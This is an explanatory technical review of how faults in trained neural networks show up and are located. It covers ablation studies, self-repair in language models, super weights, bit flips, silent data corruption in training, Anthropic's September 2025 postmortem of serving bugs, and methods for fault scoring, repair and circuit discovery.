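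Yavuz also examined one of Goodfire's demonstrations. Asked a riddle about *The Lion King*, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons left the answer unchanged. This shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary. Yavuz created similar two-step questions for three smaller models, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 possible subsets, setting the neurons in each subset to their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is.

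| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Smallest subset that changed the *Lion King* answer | Changed answers that two subsets with no shared neurons could each produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Here "changed" means that the model came to prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, over the final one. Twelve randomly chosen neurons never caused this change. The selected groups had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased the same question but much weaker effects on other questions, so they were specific to their subject.

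Alternative subsets were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 changed answers where the model's initial preference was weak, and for 4 of the 13 where it was strong. The models were small, and Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs another test. If it holds, an engineer who finds four neurons that correct an uncertain answer may have found only one of several sets that would work, and the fault may not be in any of them.

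## What happens to the output when one component fails?

Several different groups of neurons can sometimes produce the same answer, so a model may lose one group and still answer correctly. Researchers study this by disabling parts of trained networks. Removing a single component usually changes overall performance very little, but it can seriously harm performance on particular inputs. A few individual weights are so important that removing one ruins the model.

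### Removing units from image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set units in three image classifiers to zero in random order and measured how quickly accuracy fell. In the convolutional networks, each unit was the full set of detectors for one feature, covering every position in the image. Networks that had learned real patterns lost accuracy more slowly than networks that had memorised images with shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images also lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst.

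Morcos and colleagues explain this by how much capacity each network uses. Memorising takes more capacity, so a unit lost at random is more likely to be one that the output depends on. If they are right, a broken unit is harder to notice in the networks that engineers would choose to deploy.

They also tested whether the units that look most meaningful matter most. Their selectivity index compares a unit's average activation for its favourite class with its average for all the others:

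selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit whose average activation is 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity score of 0.8. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much harm its removal would do. In a network for small photographs, removing the more selective units did less harm, mostly because of a pattern in the early layers.

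Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing one unit barely affects overall accuracy, but found that it can sharply reduce accuracy on particular classes. One unit in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. With 365 equally common classes, a 50-point loss in one of them lowers the average by only 50/365, or 0.14 points.

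For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing more selective units tended to cause larger drops. The two teams' results are therefore compatible, because a selective unit can have little effect on average accuracy and still be essential for recognising one class, such as bedrooms. An engineer who checks only the average will miss the failure of such a unit.

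### The Hydra effect

In language models, removing one component can also change what later components contribute. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much each layer directly adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared this direct contribution with how far the logit actually fell when they replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts.

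"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. Removing a layer usually lowered the logit of the model's preferred token by less than that layer's direct contribution. This was unexpected, because later layers might also depend on the missing output, which would make the fall larger. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less after a layer was removed. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

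This model repaired itself even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause of such repair. Dropout switches off random units during training, so it could teach a network to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident and so favour networks that can tolerate the loss.

### Partial and noisy repair

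Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads in several models processing ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

When many of the attention heads in the later layers were removed, the rest of the model compensated on average, an effect called self-repair. The compensation was rarely complete, and for the same head it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted the token better without the head.

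Some of this repair needs no response from any later head or neuron. Just before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and all the remaining contributions grow. The logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

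If the original logit is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% increase in scale therefore offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds x to the logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but which ones depended on the prompt. In Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of cases. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

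### Every ablation is a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate after damage were already opposing the damaged component, and that removing that component only reveals the opposition.

Their experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, such as the city where a landmark stands. The researchers measured each model's margin for the correct verdict, the average logit of the right answer words minus that of the wrong ones.

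In each model, one or two neurons carried much of the difference between true and false. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. If a core neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, they can set it to any value on the line through both:

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

The number λ sets the neuron's activation. At λ = 1 the activation is normal, and at λ = −1 it is the one that belongs to the opposite verdict. At λ = 0 it is halfway between the two and carries no information about which statement the model read.

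Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint, λ = 0, is 4. Setting the neuron to 0, the usual way of removing it, gives λ = −2 on the true statement, well past the value for the opposite verdict. On the false statement it gives λ = 2, which exaggerates the correct signal. For a pair with activations of 5 and 3, the values of λ are −4 and 4. An experimenter who zeroes the neuron on every prompt therefore applies a λ that varies between prompts, without choosing it. Replacing the activation with its average or with a value from another prompt causes the same problem, although the average gives a λ close to 0 for a typical pair.

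The researchers then measured how another component further along contributed at each dose. They held the core at the chosen λ, replaced the second component's activation with its value on the partner statement, and recorded how much margin the model lost. A positive result, E, means that the component supports the correct verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the results lay close to a straight line:

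E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it depends on the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal, and one with a positive γ is a relay, which passes it on.

The table uses invented values (own = 0.5 and γ = −1) to compare this counterweight with a hypothetical backup that stays in its normal state until the core's signal has clearly reversed.

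| Dose λ | Counterweight | Backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 (opposite) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Testing only the normal model and the full swap gives −0.5 and 1.5 in both columns. The counterweight's dependence on the core never changed, even though it seems to have compensated for the swap. Only the intermediate doses distinguish the two cases.

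Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions were typically off by about 9% of the component's range. Of the 81 components tested, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. These proportions may not hold for the whole network, because the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

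The size of the slopes can be partly predicted from the weights. The slope tended to be larger when the direction that the core writes to the residual stream more closely matched the direction that a component reads, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. An engineer could therefore look for likely counterweights before removing anything, although the match doesn't predict whether a component opposes the core.

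The core carried 52.7 to 56.6% of the total effect on the verdict. In Mistral, swapping in the opposite activations for the two core neurons reduced the combined margin by 56.6%, from 11.59 to 5.03. This behaviour is much more concentrated than fact recall, which usually involves many neurons. But the swap inserts the wrong signal as well as removing the right one, so only silencing the core would probably reduce the margin less.

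The evidence for the law is good within its range. The results at intermediate doses are evidence against an abrupt switch, but they do not rule out other smooth curves. The four models performed only one task, with a one-word answer, and the response levelled off beyond λ = −1, a range that zeroing a neuron often reaches. Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the task where researchers first reported backup heads, in which the model must work out who receives something. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in the larger models, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the two teams studied different tasks and components.

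### What removal measures

An engineer who judges a component by removing it needs to know whether another component acts as a backup or a counterweight. Suppose component A adds 10 to the right answer's logit. In one network, component B is a backup that adds nothing while A is present and 7 when A is removed. In another, B is a counterweight that always subtracts 70% of whatever A adds. Removing A lowers the logit by 3 in both networks.

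| Test | Logit with a backup | Logit with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 10 | 3 |
| Remove A | 7 | 0 |
| Remove B | 10 | 10 |
| Halve A's output | 5 | 1.5 |

Removing A lowers the right answer's score by 3 in both networks, so this test alone isn't enough to tell them apart. If B is a backup, a fault in B has no effect on the output until A fails. If B is a counterweight, the network has no spare for A, and a fault in B shows up immediately, although it may look like an improvement because the right answer's score rises.

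In the network with a backup, halving A's output does more harm than removing A, because B does not compensate for a partial fault. Removing the half-broken A would improve the output from 5 to 7, so A would look harmful. In the network with the counterweight, removing A would make the output worse, so the same faulty component would look useful.

### Weights a model cannot lose

Some components have no effective backup. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting a single weight in Llama-7B to zero destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text. They call such weights super weights. The table shows the damage, including the effect on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

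| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Remove the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Remove the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Remove the super weight but restore the activation it produces | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight lies in an early MLP layer, in the matrix that converts the neurons' activations into an update to the residual stream. It multiplies an already large activation, producing an enormous value in one coordinate of the stream. That value stays the same size through the rest of the model. Restoring the value by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

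One effect of the super weight is to make very common words less likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the weight, the model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

Super weights are also unusually easy to find. Yu and colleagues ran a single prompt and looked for the layer where the inputs and outputs of the down-projection matrix spiked. The positions of the spikes identify the weight exactly. Most of the models they examined had at most three super weights, and none had more than six. In this case the residual stream makes the fault easier to locate because it preserves a signal that an engineer can trace to its source.

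Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. They also checked that the spikes did not depend on the choice of prompt. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples. Removing large weights from five other models had no measurable effect, but the researchers had chosen those weights by size alone. This shows that a large weight need not be a super weight, though those five models may still have super weights elsewhere.

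The choice of test again affected how bad the damage looked. Removing super weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity about 4,400-fold but lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions only from 73.3% to 60.5%. This suggests that a model may still rank four given answers fairly well after it loses the ability to write.

Further training can sometimes compensate for the loss of even a super weight. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes a small patch trained on a damaged OLMo-1B that recovered about 93% of the lost performance. The patch did not relearn the missing weight. It compensated through a different mechanism, which the intact model did not already have.

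### Which flipped bits matter?

Hardware can damage a weight or an activation by accident. A particle strike or a worn chip may flip one of the bits that store a number, and the effect depends mostly on which bit it is. Many language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent e and seven for a fraction f:

value = ± 2^(e−127) × (1 + f/128)

The number 0.5 has e = 126 and f = 0. Flipping one of its bits gives these results.

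| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping a fraction bit causes a small error that a network can usually tolerate. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit shrinks the weight almost to zero, which rarely matters unless it is a super weight. Flipping the highest one creates a number that can overwhelm everything added to it. Float16, another 16-bit format, has only five exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is still a huge error but a much smaller one.

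In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped bits in three open language models across 13 tasks, including mathematics and programming. In float16, flips in particular exponent bits caused the worst corruption. Layers that reduce the number of dimensions amplified errors, while layers that increase it dampened them. An MLP has both kinds of layer, since it expands the residual stream into many neurons and then compresses the result. Super weights lie in the compressing matrix. Early transformer blocks sometimes corrected errors, as did mixture-of-experts models.

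Errors were more harmful while a model was processing the prompt or producing its first token than they were later. A model stores the results of processing the prompt and reuses them for every later token, and each token it generates becomes part of its next input. One wrong value can therefore affect a whole answer even if the hardware works correctly afterwards.

Random damage usually does little harm but occasionally does a lot. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with weights stored as eight-bit integers. Each trial flipped bits at random at a rate of 3 in 10,000, so it could include many flips. Most trials left perplexity near normal, but 26 raised it above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. These integers have no exponent bits, so no single flip could produce a number as extreme as those in the table. An engineer who ran ten such trials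 would have a 59% chance of never seeing perplexity rise above 100.

### Silent corruption during training

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite Meta's report that it interrupted Llama 3 training six times in 54 days, and Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two during Gemini training.

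Most studies simulate hardware faults, but Ma and colleagues obtained 15 real servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy server, ran identical training on both and compared the results. Any difference had to come from the faulty hardware, because healthy servers always produced exactly the same numbers.

Even on the worst server, the errors at each training step changed the gradient, the list of adjustments to the weights, by at most 5.1% of its size. When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss looked the same on faulty and healthy servers, but the weights gradually drifted apart. They drifted at similar speeds on most faulty servers, even though some servers made far more errors than others. The researchers infer that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the training process itself then widens the gap.

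Most faulty servers that further trained an existing 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks produced models about as accurate as one trained on a healthy server. These models disagreed with the healthy model's answers no more often than did a model trained on healthy hardware with its examples in a different order. The answers of such a corrupted model would therefore not reveal that anything had gone wrong.

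The exception was one server where the loss jumped near the end of training on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task. The finished model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the model trained on the healthy server. On another task, the same server produced a model that scored 84.7%, slightly better than the healthy server's 83.8%. On other servers, similar jumps came earlier and training recovered.

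*TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. An error's initial size is therefore a poor guide to the harm it will do. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for suspicious weight updates and repeat the latest training step when they find one. This effectively limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

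Checking for errors can also suppress them. Ma and colleagues found that one server rarely made errors when they compared every part of the computation, but produced wrong gradients at every step when they compared less often. They think the extra checks made the chips less busy and therefore less likely to fail.

### Three bugs in Claude's servers

Engineers can face many of the same difficulties even when a model's weights are intact. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs in the systems that ran its Claude models. In early August, users began to report worse answers, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from normal complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent.

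The first bug, introduced on August 5, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made it worse, and it peaked two days later at 16%. Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated problems while others had none.

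The second bug began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai characters.

The third bug was the hardest to diagnose. The servers chose each token using a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable candidates. A fault in the compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. In December 2024, Anthropic had unknowingly hidden the fault with a workaround for a different problem, in which the most probable token sometimes disappeared because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision. In late August, its engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler fault.

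Anthropic's evaluations missed all this partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A wrong token in the middle of an answer doesn't always make the final answer wrong, so a benchmark that marks only final answers may miss it. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems. The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports did not point to any one cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's routine change.

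User reports eventually led the engineers to the bugs. The compiler fault came and went depending on which operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers then wrote a short program that reproduced the error on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors, and sent it to the engineers who had developed the approximate method.

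Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the incorrect setting and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It first saw the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5, and later noticed complaints about Opus 3 consistent with the same cause. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as well.

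## Can the component behind a known failure be found?

Engineers looking for a fault inside a trained network rarely have as clean a comparison as the one that exposed Anthropic's compiler fault. They usually have some inputs that the network gets wrong, many more that it gets right, and thousands or millions of components that could be responsible. Several methods can narrow the search, but they are better at finding components that influence a failure than at finding its cause.

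### Suspiciousness scores

Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, ranked neurons in the way that software testers rank suspicious program statements. They count a neuron as active when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. They then compare how often it is active when the network is wrong and when it is right. One of their measures, the Ochiai score, is

score = failing inputs that activate the neuron / √(all failing inputs × all inputs that activate the neuron)

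A neuron scores 1 if it is active on every failing input and no others. Suppose 20 inputs fail and 180 pass. The table also shows an older measure, Tarantula, which equals F / (F + P), where F is the share of failing inputs that activate the neuron and P is the share of passing inputs that activate it.

| Neuron | Failing inputs that activate it | Passing inputs that activate it | Ochiai | Tarantula |
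|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 90 | 18/√(20 × 108) = 0.39 | 0.64 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 10/√(20 × 15) = 0.58 | 0.95 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1/√(20 × 1) = 0.22 | 1.00 |

Neuron A is active in almost every failure, but it is also active on half the inputs that pass, so both measures rank B above it. Neuron C is active only once, and Tarantula ranks it first while Ochiai ranks it last. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* reports a similar difference in real networks. Ochiai and a third measure, Barinel, often flagged the same neurons, while Tarantula flagged different ones, especially in convolutional networks.

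Eniser and colleagues had no network with a known broken neuron, so they tested the neurons they suspected indirectly. They made small changes to correctly classified images to increase those neurons' activations. In one classifier of handwritten digits, targeting the neuron ranked most suspicious by the Ochiai measure reduced accuracy to 16%, compared with 59% for a neuron chosen at random. The suspicious neurons influence the output, but so do many neurons that aren't faulty. The researchers write that identifying a single defective neuron "has limited value" because a decision combines the effects of many, and DeepFault returns a list of suspicious neurons.

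### Causes and symptoms

A neuron can score highly even if it only passes on an error. Suppose A in the table is an early neuron with a bad weight, and B is a late neuron that supports the wrong class. A's wrong value causes failures only when another feature is present, and B is active only when both occur together. B responds correctly to its inputs, but it outranks A because its activity correlates more closely with the network's failures.

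In an extreme case, a classifier might mistake some pictures of the digit 9 for a 4. A late-layer neuron that detects 4s would be active on exactly those pictures, even if the neuron itself had no fault. DeepFault analyses each class separately, so among the 9s this neuron would get the maximum suspiciousness score of 1. In the digit classifiers that Eniser and colleagues tested, most suspect neurons were in the deeper hidden layers, whichever measure they used. The faults may have been there, but faults in early layers that affected activity in later ones would produce the same pattern. DeepFault also favours deeper layers when scores are tied.

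The score has the opposite problem with neurons that never activate. In the XOR network from the first section, only the input (1, 1) fails when h₂ is stuck at 0. The healthy unit h₁ is active on that input and on two that pass, so it scores 1/√(1 × 3) = 0.58. The broken unit h₂ is never active, so its score is 0/0 and the method wrongly selects h₁. If h₂ loses its outgoing weight instead, it is active only on the failing input, so it scores 1 and the method correctly selects it.

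### Searching for weights to repair

Repair methods often rank weights because weights are what they will change. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) looks for weights that make a classifier treat groups of people differently, for example by misclassifying one group more often. Like the earlier method Arachne, it uses each weight's gradient loss, which is how much the network's error would change if the weight changed slightly, and its forward impact, which is how much the weight contributes to the output.

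Suppose a classifier gives a wrong class a probability of 0.7. In the last layer, a weight w connects a neuron with activation a to that class. The weight adds wa to the class's score, and with the usual loss function, the gradient for the weight is 0.7a.

| Weight | Activation a | Value w | Gradient, 0.7a | Impact, wa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| R | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

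P has a large gradient partly because its neuron is very active, but it contributes little to the wrong answer. Q contributes the most. The search keeps both because neither scores higher than the other on both gradient and contribution. It drops R because Q scores higher on both.

The search covers only the last layer, where a weight affects the output directly. An earlier weight's effect passes through other neurons, which may amplify or cancel it, and there are far more earlier weights to check. The search therefore can't find a fault in an earlier layer. It would instead return last-layer weights that could offset the fault, and changing those might repair the failure even though they didn't cause it.

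*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARPEN, a method that searches more of the network. It ranks the layers first, then the neurons within the most suspicious layers. The ranking uses Shapley values, which measure a component's average contribution over every order in which the components could be added. Calculating these values exactly is infeasible for a large network, so SHARPEN approximates them with a single backward pass.

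Their main example is a classifier with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They give the same triggered image to the faulty network and to a clean one. If S(j) is the contribution of activation j, then

neuron score = |S_faulty(j) − S_clean(j)|

and a layer's score is the average over its activations. This average can hide a localised fault. Suppose that one neuron's contribution changes by 5 in a layer of 1,000, and the others don't change. The layer scores 0.005. If the same total change then spreads evenly over a later layer of 100 neurons, that layer scores 0.05. It would rank ten times higher even though it only passes the error on.

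The need for a clean network is a bigger limitation in practice, because an engineer who had one could often use it instead. SHARPEN generally contrasts inputs that trigger the failure with harmless ones, but the backdoor example depends on the clean network. On a score that combines successful repair with preserved accuracy, SHARPEN beat the best competing method for removing backdoors by up to 10.56%, and accuracy typically fell by less than 2%. This is good evidence that adjusting the chosen neurons can correct the behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the fault was in those neurons.

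A coarser search can be easier to check. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) divided the image classifier ResNet18 into an encoder, which extracts features, and a head, the final layer that turns them into a class. They trained a linear map to translate the encoder's output into the representation used by CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They then tested images that ResNet18 misclassified but CLIP classified correctly. They attributed the error to ResNet18's head if CLIP's classifier was also correct when given the translated features, and to the encoder if it was not.

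About 40% of ordinary misclassifications were encoder errors and 60% were head errors. When images had tiny changes designed to fool the network, about 90% of misclassifications were encoder errors. The researchers could also describe some errors in words, for example by checking whether the features of a misclassified truck were closer to "metallic" than to "ears".

A head error narrows the search to 5,120 weights, but an encoder error could come from any of 17 of the network's 18 main layers, and the method does not identify which. The method also counts an image as an encoder error when both the encoder and the head fail, and it relies on an accurate translation into CLIP's representation.

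### Bugs in the training code

Many tools for "fault localisation in deep learning" diagnose the program that builds and trains a network. *DeepLocalize* (2021) contrasts its own search for structural mistakes with DeepFault's search for suspicious neurons. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Jahan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that rated car crashes in photographs as minor, moderate or severe. Its accuracy was about 32%, roughly what guessing would achieve. The program had the wrong number of output neurons, an unsuitable activation function and an unsuitable loss function. On a benchmark of 52 real programs, the paper's tool detected about 94% of the faulty ones and correctly diagnosed about 63% of the root causes.

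These faults are easier to describe than a bad weight, and a programmer can often fix one by editing a line, but there may be several correct fixes. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compared existing tools against one known fix for each program, and the best tool found 31% of the listed faults on average. The researchers then looked for other changes that repaired the programs at least as well. When they counted those as correct too, the best result among the existing tools rose to 61%, and GPT-4 reached 91%.

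### Automated circuit discovery

In language models, researchers more often search for a circuit, treating attention heads and MLP layers as the nodes of a graph and the connections between them as edges. One method, ACDC, works backwards from the output, one edge at a time. It patches each edge, replacing the activation it carries with the one from a different prompt, and removes the edge if the output hardly changes. Causal tracing, which researchers use to locate stored facts, is another form of patching.

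Testing every edge separately requires a separate run for each one, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output. If an activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on the other, the estimated effect of replacing it is

(a′ − a) × slope of the output at a

This slope-based estimate works well when the output changes in a nearly straight line. It can fail when the curve flattens. For example, if the output equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for any larger activation, replacing an activation of 3 with 0 lowers the output by 1. But the slope at 3 is 0, so the method predicts no effect. A variant based on integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between 3 and 0. At 2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3, the slopes are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.4. Multiplying this by the change in activation, −3, gives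 an estimated change in output of −1.2, much closer to the true −1. This matters for finding faults because a neuron stuck at an extreme value could easily be on a flat part of the curve.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared these methods on four kinds of task. In the best known, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should answer "Mary". They measure the model's preference m for the right answer over the answer to an altered prompt, and define faithfulness as

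f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

where "empty" means that every component has its value from the altered prompt. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit under test, f is 7/8, or 0.875. One of the benchmark's scores averages the distance between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, then measured how often each method ranked a real circuit edge above an irrelevant one. Chance is 0.5 on that test, and higher is better.

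| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen2.5 0.5B, names | Llama 3.1 8B, harder science questions | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

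Exact patching did best on GPT-2 but worse than chance on the known circuit. The second result is surprising because exact patching measures each edge's effect directly. The researchers could run it on only a few examples, which may partly explain the result. It also tests edges one at a time, and removing several together can have a different effect. Even the best method ranked an irrelevant edge above a real one 19% of the time.

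Later work on the benchmark has improved some of these scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that some edges helped the model answer correctly on one sample of prompts and hindered it on another. One team filtered out such edges, made other changes, and achieved distances of 0.01 to 0.08 on eight combinations of model and task. On a ninth, multiple-choice questions with Llama, its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for simple attribution patching.

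Other methods, such as *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2026), search for the whole circuit together. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tested, on 12 of the benchmark's combinations, a method that accounts for interactions between components. Its average distance was about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for a rival method called MAttr. These circuits consisted of whole components, so the numbers aren't comparable with those in the table. MAttr's circuits reached high faithfulness at smaller sizes, but they often overshot the full model's preference for the right answer. A circuit that overshoots may have left out components that reduce this preference, and a faulty component could be one of them.

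A better faithfulness score also doesn't guarantee a more trustworthy circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same discovery method. The circuit with the better score sometimes behaved worse on new prompts, and how often this happened depended on the choice of replacement values.

None of these results directly measures how well the methods find faults. The benchmark includes only combinations where the model is right at least 75% of the time, so it mostly tests whether a method can explain success. An engineer who wants to explain a failure also needs pairs of prompts that differ in the right way. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit analysis, identifies constructing such pairs as the main reason researchers have mostly kept to a few standard tasks.

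### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfectly faithful circuit may leave out the faulty component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a model that has one input X, either 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the model perfectly if B is set to 0, as does one containing only B if A is set to 0, and so does the full pair. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, because the single-component circuits are the same size.

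The circuit that a search reports can then depend on the order of its steps. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A because B is enough, and it must then keep B. The engineer would conclude that A plays no part. But if A later sticks at 1, the output is wrong whenever X is 0, and the published circuit would leave out the faulty component.

Changing components one at a time identifies the right circuit in this example. If X is 0 and an experimenter forces A to 1, the full model outputs 1, while the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components passes every test of this kind. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits, and self-repair can change which paths matter from one input to another.

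The number of candidates can be very large. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counted them in an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and found 85 circuits that reproduced the network perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

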